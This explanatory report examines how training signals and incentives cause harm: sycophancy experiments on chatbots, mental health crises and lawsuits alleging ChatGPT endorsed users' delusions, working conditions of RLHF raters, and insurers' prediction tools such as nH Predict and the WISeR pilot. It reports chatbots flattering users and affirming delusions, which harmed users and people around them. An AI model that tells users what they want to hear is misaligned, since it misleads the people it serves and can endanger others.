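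The researchers did not train a model on these choices, so they can't say how much sycophancy such training would cause. They worked at Meta, which trains its own models on such data, but they have published their code for others to check.

#### Instructions for AI graders

Next, the team had Claude Opus write grading instructions for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. The prompt did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

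Researchers chose 20 qualities especially likely to cause trouble and trained a small Llama model with graders that emphasised or suppressed each one. After 1,000 steps, models agreed inappropriately in 39.88 percent of tests when the grader emphasised the quality and 36.93 percent when the grader suppressed it. The gap was small but grew throughout training. With 20 qualities picked at random, emphasising a quality sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. This suggests that a company can introduce sycophancy through a well-meant definition of kindness, but not that most such definitions would do so.

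#### What the chatbot knows about the user

Personalisation had the largest effect. The researchers gave 14 finished models a paragraph about an invented user, followed by a message from that user, and compared the answers with those the models gave without the profile. With the profile, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points. It rose for every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone other than the user made little difference.

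The effect was weaker when a long conversation came between the profile and the message. This matters for product design because a company can choose whether its chatbot consults a profile before answering a particular question. The experiment also makes it more credible that memory worsened GPT-4o's sycophancy for some users. However, the researchers wrote the test messages to provoke sycophancy, so the rates do not describe ordinary use.

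The models also agreed inappropriately more often when the user's message signalled little openness to disagreement. Without a profile, they did so with 34.2 percent of these messages, compared with 14.0 percent of messages that signalled a lot of openness.

### How unevenly the harm falls

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, and that 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI then reported 800 million weekly users, so that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, though some may be in both groups. The company warned that such conversations are rare and hard to count, so its estimates could change as its methods improve.

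These figures describe ChatGPT's users in a given week but don't show whether it harmed them. Among hundreds of millions of people, some will have psychosis or mania for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and may talk about it with ChatGPT. To measure ChatGPT's effect, OpenAI would have to compare these users with similar people who used a different version or didn't use it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The reporters could describe how each crisis developed, which readers can't learn from OpenAI's percentages. But the reporters were looking for crises, so their count is weak evidence of how common these are, and nobody can know what would have happened to these people without ChatGPT.

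In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, researchers randomly assigned participants to use a chatbot through text or one of two voice styles, and to have different kinds of conversation with it. They did not assign how long participants spent with the chatbot, so the link between heavy use and poor outcomes is only a correlation.

*Characterizing the spiral*, a review of research on delusions associated with AI, cites work by Moore and colleagues in which people tended to continue conversations after a chatbot had endorsed their delusions. This is a correlation too, and people who already hold a delusion firmly may both receive more endorsement and talk for longer. None of these counts or comparisons shows that a chatbot caused the harm.

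Sycophancy can also help some people. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many people found the flattery irritating, but some who were isolated or dealing with trauma sought affirmation and said it supported them. Others compared their need for it to an addiction.

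People who post on Reddit about a chatbot aren't typical users, and someone can sincerely report a benefit while becoming more dependent. Still, the reported benefits are a good reason not to train models to be cold. A chatbot can acknowledge that a person is frightened without agreeing that her neighbours are spying on her.

### Why A/B tests miss rare harm

Suppose a company tests a new version of a chatbot on 10,000 users and leaves another 10,000 with the old one. If 0.07 percent of users show signs of psychosis or mania in an ordinary week, the company should expect 7 cases among users of the old version. If the new version raises the rate by half, the company should expect 10.5 cases among users of the new one.

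That difference could easily arise by chance. Even if the new version had no effect, the chance of seeing 11 or more cases among its users would be about 10 percent. If it did raise the rate by half, there would still be roughly a one-in-four chance that its users had no more cases than the others. At 800 million weekly users, the same increase would mean 280,000 more people each week.

The company could detect the increase with a larger trial. The approximate figures below are for a company that counts cases perfectly and uses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

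| Users of each version | Expected cases, old version | Expected cases, new version | Chance of detecting the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 10.5 | 13% |
| 50,000 | 35 | 52.5 | 46% |
| 110,000 | 77 | 115.5 | 79% |
| 200,000 | 140 | 210 | 96% |

OpenAI has more than enough users for the largest of these trials, but a team interested in retention may consider a trial of 10,000 adequate. A trial of that size would probably detect an increase from 60 to 62 percent in the share of users who return to the new version, because thousands of people in each group return. It can therefore give the company good evidence of a commercial benefit but almost no information about a rare harm.

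Counting cases perfectly is also unrealistic. If an automatic system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000, it would add about 10 false alarms to each group of 10,000 users, more than the 7 real cases expected with the old version. The company could have clinicians review the flagged conversations, but it would have to decide to look for this harm before the trial began.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that tests of single sessions miss harms, such as growing reliance on the chatbot or withdrawal from friends, that build up through repeated small nudges. A user who goes into hospital may stop using the product, and the company's records would show only that she had left.

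Anderson and colleagues also point out that nearly all these tests measure effects on individual users, leaving effects on everyone else to be checked later, if at all. A larger or longer trial would not solve this problem, because the user's mother or former girlfriend is not in either group.

### People who never used the chatbot

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued OpenAI, its investor Microsoft and Sam Altman in San Francisco that December. The lawsuit's claims about ChatGPT's part in the deaths are allegations.

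According to the complaint, ChatGPT spent months confirming Soelberg's belief that people were conspiring against him. It allegedly agreed that his mother's printer was a surveillance device and that she had tried to poison him through his car's air vents. The estate says ChatGPT failed to direct him to real mental health care and encouraged him to see his mother as an enemy.

Soelberg had lived with serious mental health problems for years, so the conversations alone can't show whether he would have killed Adams without them. When the estate sued, OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the claims. According to the complaint, Adams had never used ChatGPT, so she had no subscription to cancel, and no trial of the product would have recorded the harm to her.

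In April 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in San Francisco over stalking by her former boyfriend. She alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions, including his beliefs that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were pursuing him. She also says he used it to write official-looking psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and employer.

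Doe's case differs from Adams's because she says OpenAI had warnings. According to her complaint, the company's automatic safety system suspended the man's account in August 2025 over possible activity involving mass-casualty weapons, and an employee restored it the next day. Doe says she reported him that November. If this is true, the company had information about a possible victim that it could not have gotten from satisfaction scores, and the man could still use ChatGPT.

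When she sued, Doe also asked for an emergency court order. Her lawyers said OpenAI agreed to suspend the man's account but refused her other requests, including one to tell her if he tried to use ChatGPT again.

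## Costs to the workers who rate answers

Users and their relatives usually suffer from a faulty signal only after a company has released the model. Raters suffer earlier, while producing the judgements the model learns from. The two harms may be connected, because a rater who can't spare the time to check an answer is more likely to reward one that merely sounds right.

### From the developer to the rater

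Developers often buy ratings from data vendors, which recruit people through online platforms and pay them as independent contractors. Scale AI, which is 49 percent owned by Meta, runs a platform called Outlier. Outlier's contractors write prompts, rank chatbot answers and correct mistakes, as Rijo explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026). Mercor, a rival of Scale AI, recruits professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Google outsources rating to firms such as GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi.

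In a standard Outlier task, a rater has to choose the better reply and explain why it is better, according to La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA*. The rater may not know which developer will use the result. Mercor has kept contractors from knowing whose model they are training, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. A rater who doesn't know who the developer is can't complain to them about a tight deadline, even if the developer set it.

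Outlier says it has more than 900,000 registered experts in 52 countries and has paid them over $600 million. That is an average of less than $700 each, so many people who sign up must get little or no work. DiPLab, a French research group, studied 35 European raters, who earned an average of 1,214 euros a month on the platform. Some made about 100 euros and others more than 4,000, and many relied on Outlier for at least 70 percent of their income.

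### A ten-minute task

Suppose a platform pays $5 for comparing two answers and allows 10 minutes. One rater picks the answer that sounds more knowledgeable and finishes on time. Another looks up the facts, which takes 20 minutes. The table shows what each would earn per hour under three payment rules.

| Payment rule | Fast rater | Careful rater |
|---|---|---|
| $5 per task, however long it takes | $30 | $15 |
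| $5 per task, but nothing after ten minutes | $30 | $0 |
| $30 an hour for all time worked | $30 | $30 |

A checked comparison costs the client $10 with hourly pay but only $5 with a fixed price. Under the fixed price, the careful rater in effect pays the other $5 by working for half the hourly rate. She can raise her income by checking less, and the client may never notice, because careful and less careful raters submit the same kind of answer.

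Some raters describe terms close to the second rule. Clubic's *IA : des travailleurs de l'ombre portent plainte pour violation des règles* reports that Outlier contractors had 20 minutes for a task and lost half of their $20 hourly rate if they took longer. Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, alleges in a lawsuit that Scale promised $25 to $40 an hour but reduced or denied pay when people exceeded the time limit, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025).

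Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert it calls Victoria, who had enjoyed watching her earnings rise on a dashboard. Then the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she got no pay for assignments that ran over. The project's workforce also tripled, so she had to compete for tasks as well as finish them faster.

Bonuses can add to the pressure. Thomas Le Bonniec, who led the DiPLab study, said raters had told him they were offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. A rater who worked 16 of those hours would have less than five minutes per task.

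According to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, Scale says that contributors know their pay rates before they accept a task, and that the rates reflect skills, location and project details. This answers a complaint about surprise deductions if raters also know the time limit, but it doesn't help a rater who accepts a task and then finds that the facts take twice as long to check as expected. Clients need some protection too, since hourly pay without a limit would reward dawdling. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of annotation research, recommends hourly rates based on how long tasks actually take, with more money for difficult items.

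### Agreement checks and closed accounts

Developers also compare raters' choices with those of other raters or experts. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one project that relied on a "super group" of annotators who often agreed with experts. It also cites a 63 percent agreement rate among Anthropic's annotators, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance.

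Scoring raters by how often they agree with the majority is a reasonable way for a vendor to find people who click at random, but it can also penalise careful raters. Suppose three raters see the two answers about the parking fine. Two prefer the confident answer, which is wrong, and the third looks up the rule and picks the hedged one. The only rater who checked gets the lowest score, which gives her a reason to guess what the others will choose next time. Comparing her choice with an expert's would avoid this, provided the expert had looked up the rule too.

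A low mark matters more when the platform can remove workers at will. Cook reports in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* that Outlier's terms let it withhold "some or all amounts accrued" if it finds a violation, and close accounts "immediately without prior notice for any reason". The terms of Remotasks, another Scale platform, had the same wording in 2021. In *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, one Outlier worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that he had earned about $20 to $30 comparing answers when the company accused him of breaching its policy, suspended his account and paid him nothing.

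Platforms have to deal with real fraud, and this description doesn't show whether he broke a rule. But a rater who could lose her account and her unpaid earnings has good reason to choose an answer nobody will question.

### Whether working conditions change the ratings

There are very few measurements of the costs to workers who rate chatbot answers. *Counting on Consensus* cites studies of other annotation work in which strict viewing-time limits reduced performance, and long sessions without breaks caused fatigue and made responses less consistent. The same plausibly happens when people compare chatbot answers, but that task requires more reading and often some research, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

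*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether raters' distress or exhaustion could affect the models they train. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and related work. It does not claim direct evidence that strain changed RLHF raters' preferences or entered the training data of any particular model. The paper calls for audits that record raters' conditions alongside their choices.

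Wen and colleagues gave all their evaluators the same three minutes for each story answer, so their experiment can't show what difference the limit made. A better test would give the same pairs of answers to two groups, one with a fixed price and ten minutes, the other with hourly pay and as much time as they needed. A vendor could collect both groups' choices cheaply, and researchers could then train a reward model on each set and compare how often the two models favoured false answers.

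### Pay and unpaid time

Advertised pay rates usually leave out unpaid work such as training and waiting for tasks. A study quoted by AlgorithmWatch found that workers on one platform spent 7.8 unpaid hours for every 14.8 paid ones, so about 34 percent of their working time was unpaid. At that ratio, a worker on an advertised rate of $20 an hour earns about $13 per hour worked.

Amber Rogowicz, who worked for Outlier in 2024, alleged in a lawsuit that she typically worked about ten hours a day and was paid for five. According to *Scale AI hit by its second employee wage lawsuit*, her suit put the effective rate at $15 an hour, a dollar below California's minimum wage at the time.

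Experts start at higher rates but face similar deductions. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, by a writer called circe, describes a friend who created mathematics problems for Outlier while at university. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but half the tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25 an hour. If the two kinds of task took equally long, he would have averaged $37.50 an hour, before counting the introductory training. That took about three hours, at least two of them unpaid. He also got nothing for a problem that the model solved quickly, because the platform considered it too easy.

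Pay also varies by country. Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States, $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania and $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. Cook describes the American and Philippine jobs as the same work. But according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), cardiologists on the platform design complex heart cases and check AI-generated reports, so some of the gap reflects medical training. The rate for a Filipino cardiologist would be a fairer comparison.

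*The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People* (Vermes) cites research by the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, in which 22 percent of data workers said they had experienced homelessness because of low wages. It also cites a study in which about 86 percent had struggled to pay their bills. A report that Scale commissioned from Oxford Economics said many annotators saw the work as a stepping stone to a better career (Combs 2025, *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators are*). The union and Scale both have an interest in the findings, which are compatible because people often hope to leave a badly paid job.

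Some raters are paid well. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida, earns as much from 20 hours a week with Mercor as from 40 hours at her main job, according to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*. She also doesn't depend on the contract, which makes her less vulnerable than someone whose only income comes from one platform.

Contracts can end without warning. Business Insider reported that in November 2025 Mercor told thousands of contractors that a large project for Meta was over because of "project scope changes", then offered them similar work at lower pay. The contractors had expected the project to last until December. A designer who labelled videos for Meta told the journalist Josh Dzieza that her rate had fallen from $21 to $16 an hour when the same work reappeared under another name.

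### Disturbing material

Gazetteer SF reported that Scale contractors sued the company in January 2025, alleging that it gave them no mental health support while making them "immerse themselves in deeply unsettling, often traumatic scenarios" to train AI models. The claim concerns people who train models for safety, who may have to read or write the material a model should refuse to produce.

*Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* (Down, 2026) reported on other work by Outlier contractors, including transcribing the soundtracks of pornography. The Guardian interviewed ten of them. Qubit's *Emberek százezrei kapnak fizetést azért, hogy a te családi Facebook-fotóid alapján tanítsák* (2026) reported that Scale had told workers they would not encounter nudity or gore, but that one had to mark babies' genitals in photographs and others labelled videos of people vomiting. Ten interviews can show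 that such tasks existed, but not how common they were.

A Kenyan labeller told AFP (2025) that labellers have had to zoom in on dead people's wounds and trace their outlines. Kenya has no law on data annotation. In March 2023, a Kenyan judge's temporary order blocked the dismissal of 260 Facebook content moderators and barred Meta from moving their work to another contractor. Meta then shifted the work to West Africa, according to Cook. Image labelling and moderation differ from rating chatbot answers, so these cases are better evidence of how the industry treats workers than of how RLHF work affects them psychologically.

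### What raters have recovered

In McKinney's case, Scale and the other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses. They denied breaking the law and maintained that the workers were independent contractors. The court gave preliminary approval and scheduled a final hearing for 30 October 2026, but the judge had not ruled by 17 November, according to Infobae. Lawyers may take up to about $4.2 million, which would leave around $8.3 million before administrative costs. We don't know what share of the workers' losses this would cover, because no court has determined how much Scale owed them.

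A federal investigation into Scale's pay practices ended in May 2025 after nearly a year. Scale said it was "pleased", according to Verdict's *US Labor Department ends fair pay probe into Scale AI*. The same month, a worker filed a proposed class action in California against Surge AI, another vendor that supplies Meta and OpenAI. The worker alleges that Surge wrongly treated annotators as contractors and so denied them a minimum wage and overtime, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025).

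The Texas lawsuit *White v. Mercor* alleges that Mercor misclassified lawyers, doctors and engineers while setting their rates, watching their screens and deducting hours before it paid them. Mercor asked the court to send the case to individual arbitration. The court ruled on the request on 12 November 2026 but had not published its decision by 16 November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among Mercor's clients but are not defendants.

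Arbitration matters because a person owed a few hundred dollars will rarely find it worthwhile to pursue a vendor alone. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, cites reporting that a crowdwork platform used by Google had required workers to waive their right to collective legal action.

Raters also bear risks from the data platforms collect about them. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries, alleging that up to 19 trackers followed Outlier workers and recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements. Scale calls the claims unfounded and says workers consent to its practices. No regulator had ruled when Rijo reported the complaints.

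Hackers allegedly exposed Mercor contractors' interview recordings, facial data and screenshots. By April 2026, the company faced at least seven proposed class actions and strongly disputed the claims, calling them speculative, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026).

### Experts and AI graders

Vendors have moved towards specialists but still use low-paid raters. Infobae's *La revolución laboral de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that by January 2026 Mercor was paying about 30,000 specialists a total of $2 million a day, at an average of more than $95 an hour. That is about $67 a day each, or roughly 40 minutes of work, so most of them cannot have been working full time. Outlier still recruits in Tanzania and the Philippines for a small fraction of Mercor's average rate.

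Some poorer workers have already lost this work because Remotasks closed in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024. Scale attributed the closures to stronger security protocols and said it had given three weeks' notice, but later admitted that Kenyan workers never received it because of operational errors.

AI graders threaten the jobs of raters at every level of pay. More than 200 people working on Google's AI products lost their jobs in August 2025, most of them at GlobalLogic, according to Goreja (2025), who cites WIRED. Particle.news' *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects* notes that internal documents showed GlobalLogic was trying to automate rating with data from its human raters. At least two former raters complained to the National Labor Relations Board that GlobalLogic had dismissed them for organising and speaking up about conditions. Automation and retaliation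 could both have played a part, so the layoffs don't show how many jobs AI graders have eliminated.

There appears to be no public count of how many ratings now come from experts, cheaper workers or AI systems, but the effects of using each are easier to trace. Experts' fees make each judgement more expensive for the developer, although the experts still risk unpaid time and cancelled contracts. An AI grader saves the developer money and can spare people from viewing disturbing images, but the raters it replaces lose income. If it was trained on ratings from people who had ten minutes for a 20-minute task, it may also repeat their mistakes across millions of answers, and users will bear the consequences.

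## Costs to people judged by institutions that use AI

Leaving a hospital that ranks its patients by software, or a benefits office that uses software to calculate debts, is much harder than it is for a rater to look for other work or a user to switch chatbots. The people these institutions judge often don't know what the software measures. Job applicants face a similar problem with hiring software, which is the subject of the lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*.

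Most of the systems that have caused trouble so far are simpler than chat models. They use past records to estimate a cost, a length of stay or an income. The institution chooses what to estimate and what to do with the result, and both choices tend to reflect what it has to pay for.

### Health spending as a proxy for illness

American health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so many health systems use software to find the patients who need help most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. According to SCAN Health Plan's slides about the study, *dissecting algorithmic bias*, the software covered 70 million patients a year.

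The software accurately predicted how much each patient's care would cost. But in the United States, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Predicting cost seemed sensible because sick people need more care and insurers already hold billing records for everyone.

Two patients' care can cost the same even when one patient is sicker. In an invented example, a White patient has three chronic conditions and sees her doctors regularly, at a cost of $8,000 a year. A Black patient has five conditions but sees doctors less often, so her care also costs $8,000. The software correctly predicts $8,000 for both and gives them the same score, so the sicker woman gets no priority if the programme has only one place left. The insurer won't notice the mistake in next year's bills, because untreated conditions cost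 it little.

Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They also trained models on the same patients to predict different outcomes. When the model predicted total cost, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group. When it predicted the number of active chronic conditions, they made up 26.7 percent. This is still well below 46.5 percent, the share that would result if Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill, which no prediction achieved.

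The researchers then worked with the software's developer on a version that predicted both health and cost. Without any new data about the patients, this version cut by 84 percent the excess illness among Black patients compared with White patients who had the same score.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so its figures may not apply elsewhere. But the same kind of bias could arise in any system that uses spending to measure need. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* now includes a check on whether a model's target is an appropriate proxy for patients' health or needs. Routine checks are still difficult because, as *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports, researchers have not agreed on a quantitative method for finding bias in models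 already in use.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that a conventional evaluation would still have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured target. Cost may even have been the right target for an institution that mainly wanted to save money, because expensive patients offer the largest savings. There is no evidence that anyone intended to disadvantage Black patients. The patients who missed out could not have told from their own scores that they had been disadvantaged.

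### The nH Predict lawsuit

Insurers also use predictions to decide when to stop paying for care. After a serious injury, an elderly patient may spend several weeks in a rehabilitation facility. A tool called nH Predict estimates how many days she should need by comparing her with about six million earlier patients. Its developer, naviHealth, has belonged to UnitedHealth Group since 2020.

Such an estimate can help a family plan for a patient's return home. It is less suitable as a limit, because some patients recover more slowly than average, and earlier stays depended on both what patients needed and what insurers would pay for. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, says in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that internal documents show naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the projected days.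 Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the target applied to an employee's average across many patients, it would allow for some slow recoveries, but each extra week for one patient would have to be offset by shorter stays for others. An employee could meet the target by ending coverage on the predicted day. The prediction would then look accurate in the insurer's records, even if the patient went home unable to climb the stairs.

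Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023, alleging that the company had used a faulty program to cut off care they still needed. HEALTH CARE un-covered puts the families' spending in the named cases at around $220,000.

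UnitedHealthcare says its medical directors make coverage decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that staff use the tool to suggest care and help plan a patient's next step, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). Even if this is true, the tool's prediction could still have a lot of influence, because a doctor may sign every denial after employees with a target to meet have prepared the case. How closely doctors examined these cases is one of the most important facts in dispute.

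#### The "90 percent error rate"

The lawsuit over nH Predict alleges that about 90 percent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Press reports and social media posts have often cited the first figure as nH Predict's overall error rate.

On those numbers, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would review the other 9,980 denials. If each reversal corrected a mistake, the error rate for all 10,000 could be from 0.18 to 99.98 percent. It is probably below 90 percent, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. Some appeals succeed because a doctor supplies records that the insurer had not seen.

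Checking a random sample of denials gives a better estimate. The inspector general of the US health department did this for large Medicare Advantage insurers, private companies that cover people who choose an alternative to traditional Medicare. Its report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), found that 13 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample came from one week in 2019 and included many kinds of care, so the rate for rehabilitation stays could be much higher or lower.

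#### The state of the case

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law barred most of the patients' claims. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty to carry out a contract in good faith. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to provide information on how nH Predict was built, whether the company designed it to replace doctors, and what savings it expected from buying naviHealth.

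By October 2026 the parties were preparing to argue over whether the case could proceed as a class action. No court has decided whether the program caused wrongful denials. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. A separate suit alleges that Cigna's PxDx system let the insurer's doctors reject claims in batches, at a rate of about one claim per second. If that is true, a doctor's approval of a denial is very weak evidence that a doctor considered the claim.

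### Why appeals leave most losses with patients

Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 claims, each from a different patient. If 2 percent of the patients appeal and 90 percent of those 20 appeals succeed, 18 patients get their money and the other 982 bear the loss. If the insurer counts only reversed decisions as errors, it will record 18 errors instead of 1,000.

The table shows how the result changes with the share of patients who appeal, assuming that 90 percent of appeals succeed each time.

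| Share of patients who appeal | Appeals | Denials reversed | Losses left with patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, as alleged for nH Predict | 2 | About 2 | About 998 |
| 2% | 20 | 18 | 982 |
| 12%, as for all Medicare Advantage denials in 2023 | 120 | 108 | 892 |
| 50% | 500 | 450 | 550 |

Even when half the patients appeal, most of the losses remain. The figures for Medicare Advantage are less extreme than those in the lawsuit, but most refusals still go unchallenged. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that in 2023 the private plans refused 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of the refusals, and more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. Nobody challenged the other 2.8 million or so refusals, an unknown share of which were justified.

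When a patient wins an appeal, the insurer doesn't necessarily pay more than the claim it already owed and the cost of handling the appeal. If each of the 1,000 claims was worth $5,000, the insurer pays $90,000 to the 18 patients who win and keeps the $4.91 million it owed the others. A penalty on each reversal would have to be about $273,000 to remove that gain, nearly 55 times the value of a claim.

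If a developer trained a model on the insurer's past decisions and treated every denial that was not overturned as correct, the training data would include 982 wrong denials labelled as correct and only 18 labelled as wrong. The model would learn to make the same mistakes, and tests on the insurer's records would still show high accuracy.

### The case for automated review

Insurers and governments have good reason to check claims. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Program Integrity* that Medicare made $63 billion in improper payments in 2026. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, made $34.0 billion of these, equal to 7.3 percent of all its payments. The figures show that the existing system makes many mistakes in favour of those who bill it, though they include payments with missing paperwork and so don't measure fraud or useless treatment.

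Patients can benefit when coverage is refused. *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), a notice from the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), cites a study estimating that treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths. The notice also describes an earlier trial of prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips, in which providers asked whether Medicare would cover a trip before supplying it. CMS reports lower spending on services that needed this approval, and an evaluation of the trial found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

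People who review claims also make errors. In the inspector general's study, 18 percent of the refused payment requests met the relevant rules. Most of these refusals came from human errors in manual review, such as overlooking a document, or from errors in processing systems. Software that finds overlooked documents could prevent some of these refusals. Private plans told CMS that software had let them approve some requests almost instantly when the criteria were very clear.

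This evidence best supports using software to review claims and quickly approve straightforward ones. It is less informative about whether software can identify treatments a patient doesn't need, especially when the company operating it earns money from refusals.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare had rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026 CMS introduced it for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, under a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. The services include steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS assigned each state to a technology company that uses AI to help review requests. A provider can perform a service without requesting authorization, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

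#### How the companies earn money

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out how the agency calculates each company's pay. For a refused request, the formula is

$$\text{payment} = 0.25 \times B \times (1 - d) \times q$$

where $B$ is Medicare's average spending on the service in that area, $d$ is the share of such claims that Medicare already refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, and $q$ depends on the company's quality score. A score of 85 percent or more gives the full payment, a score from 60 to 84 percent gives 95 percent of it, and anything lower still gives 90 percent.

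For a service with average spending of $10,000 and a previous refusal rate of 10 percent, the company would receive the following amounts.

| Decision | Payment to the company |
|---|---|
| Approves the request | $0 |
| Refuses it, and the refusal stands; good quality score | $2,250 |
| Refuses it, and the refusal stands; worst quality score | $2,025 |
| Refuses it, but a resubmission or appeal succeeds | $0 |

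A refusal with an even chance of being reversed is worth an average of $1,125 to the company before the cost of reviewing it, while an approval is worth nothing. The company therefore has a financial reason to refuse in close cases, unless further reviews or the risk of a penalty would cost it more.

CMS argues that the rules discourage wrongful refusals. According to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a clinician must review every refusal, and the company can earn only one payment per patient for a service, however many times the provider resubmits the request. The company bears the cost of reviewing resubmissions. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or end a company's contract. Providers with an approval rate of at least 90 percent can earn an exemption from review.

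Losing the contract would be a much more serious penalty than losing a tenth of each payment, but it would happen only if CMS found the errors through audits. If appeals are the only check, the company keeps its payment for every wrongful refusal that nobody challenges, as in the example of the 982 patients.

#### Early results

Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the pilot began. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the first six months, use of spinal steroid injections fell 15.0 percent from earlier levels and use of the other services in the pilot fell 19.5 percent. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that the new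 reviews caused the decline.

The study could not show whether patients missed useless treatment or treatment they needed. Either would count as averted spending when the companies' pay was calculated. A decline in use also does not prove that the companies refused all the missing treatments, because some doctors may have stopped requesting them.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS and obtained records showing that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved. Companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. Officials estimated that the company in Texas approved 62 percent of requests at the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*.

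High refusal rates don't prove that the refusals were wrong. CMS chose these services because it suspected waste, and a provider can resubmit a request with better records. But CMS confronted four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals, according to letters from January to March described in Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. A member of Congress said CMS had ordered Virtix to submit a plan for correcting its delays, but the company told Healthcare Dive that it had received no such order.

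Some of the problems were unrelated to the incentive to refuse requests. Innovaccer, the company assigned to Ohio, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready, though it earned nothing from those approvals. Providers there still complained of long waits and poor communication, and one described watching three patients cry because they had heard nothing about a procedure for spinal fractures.

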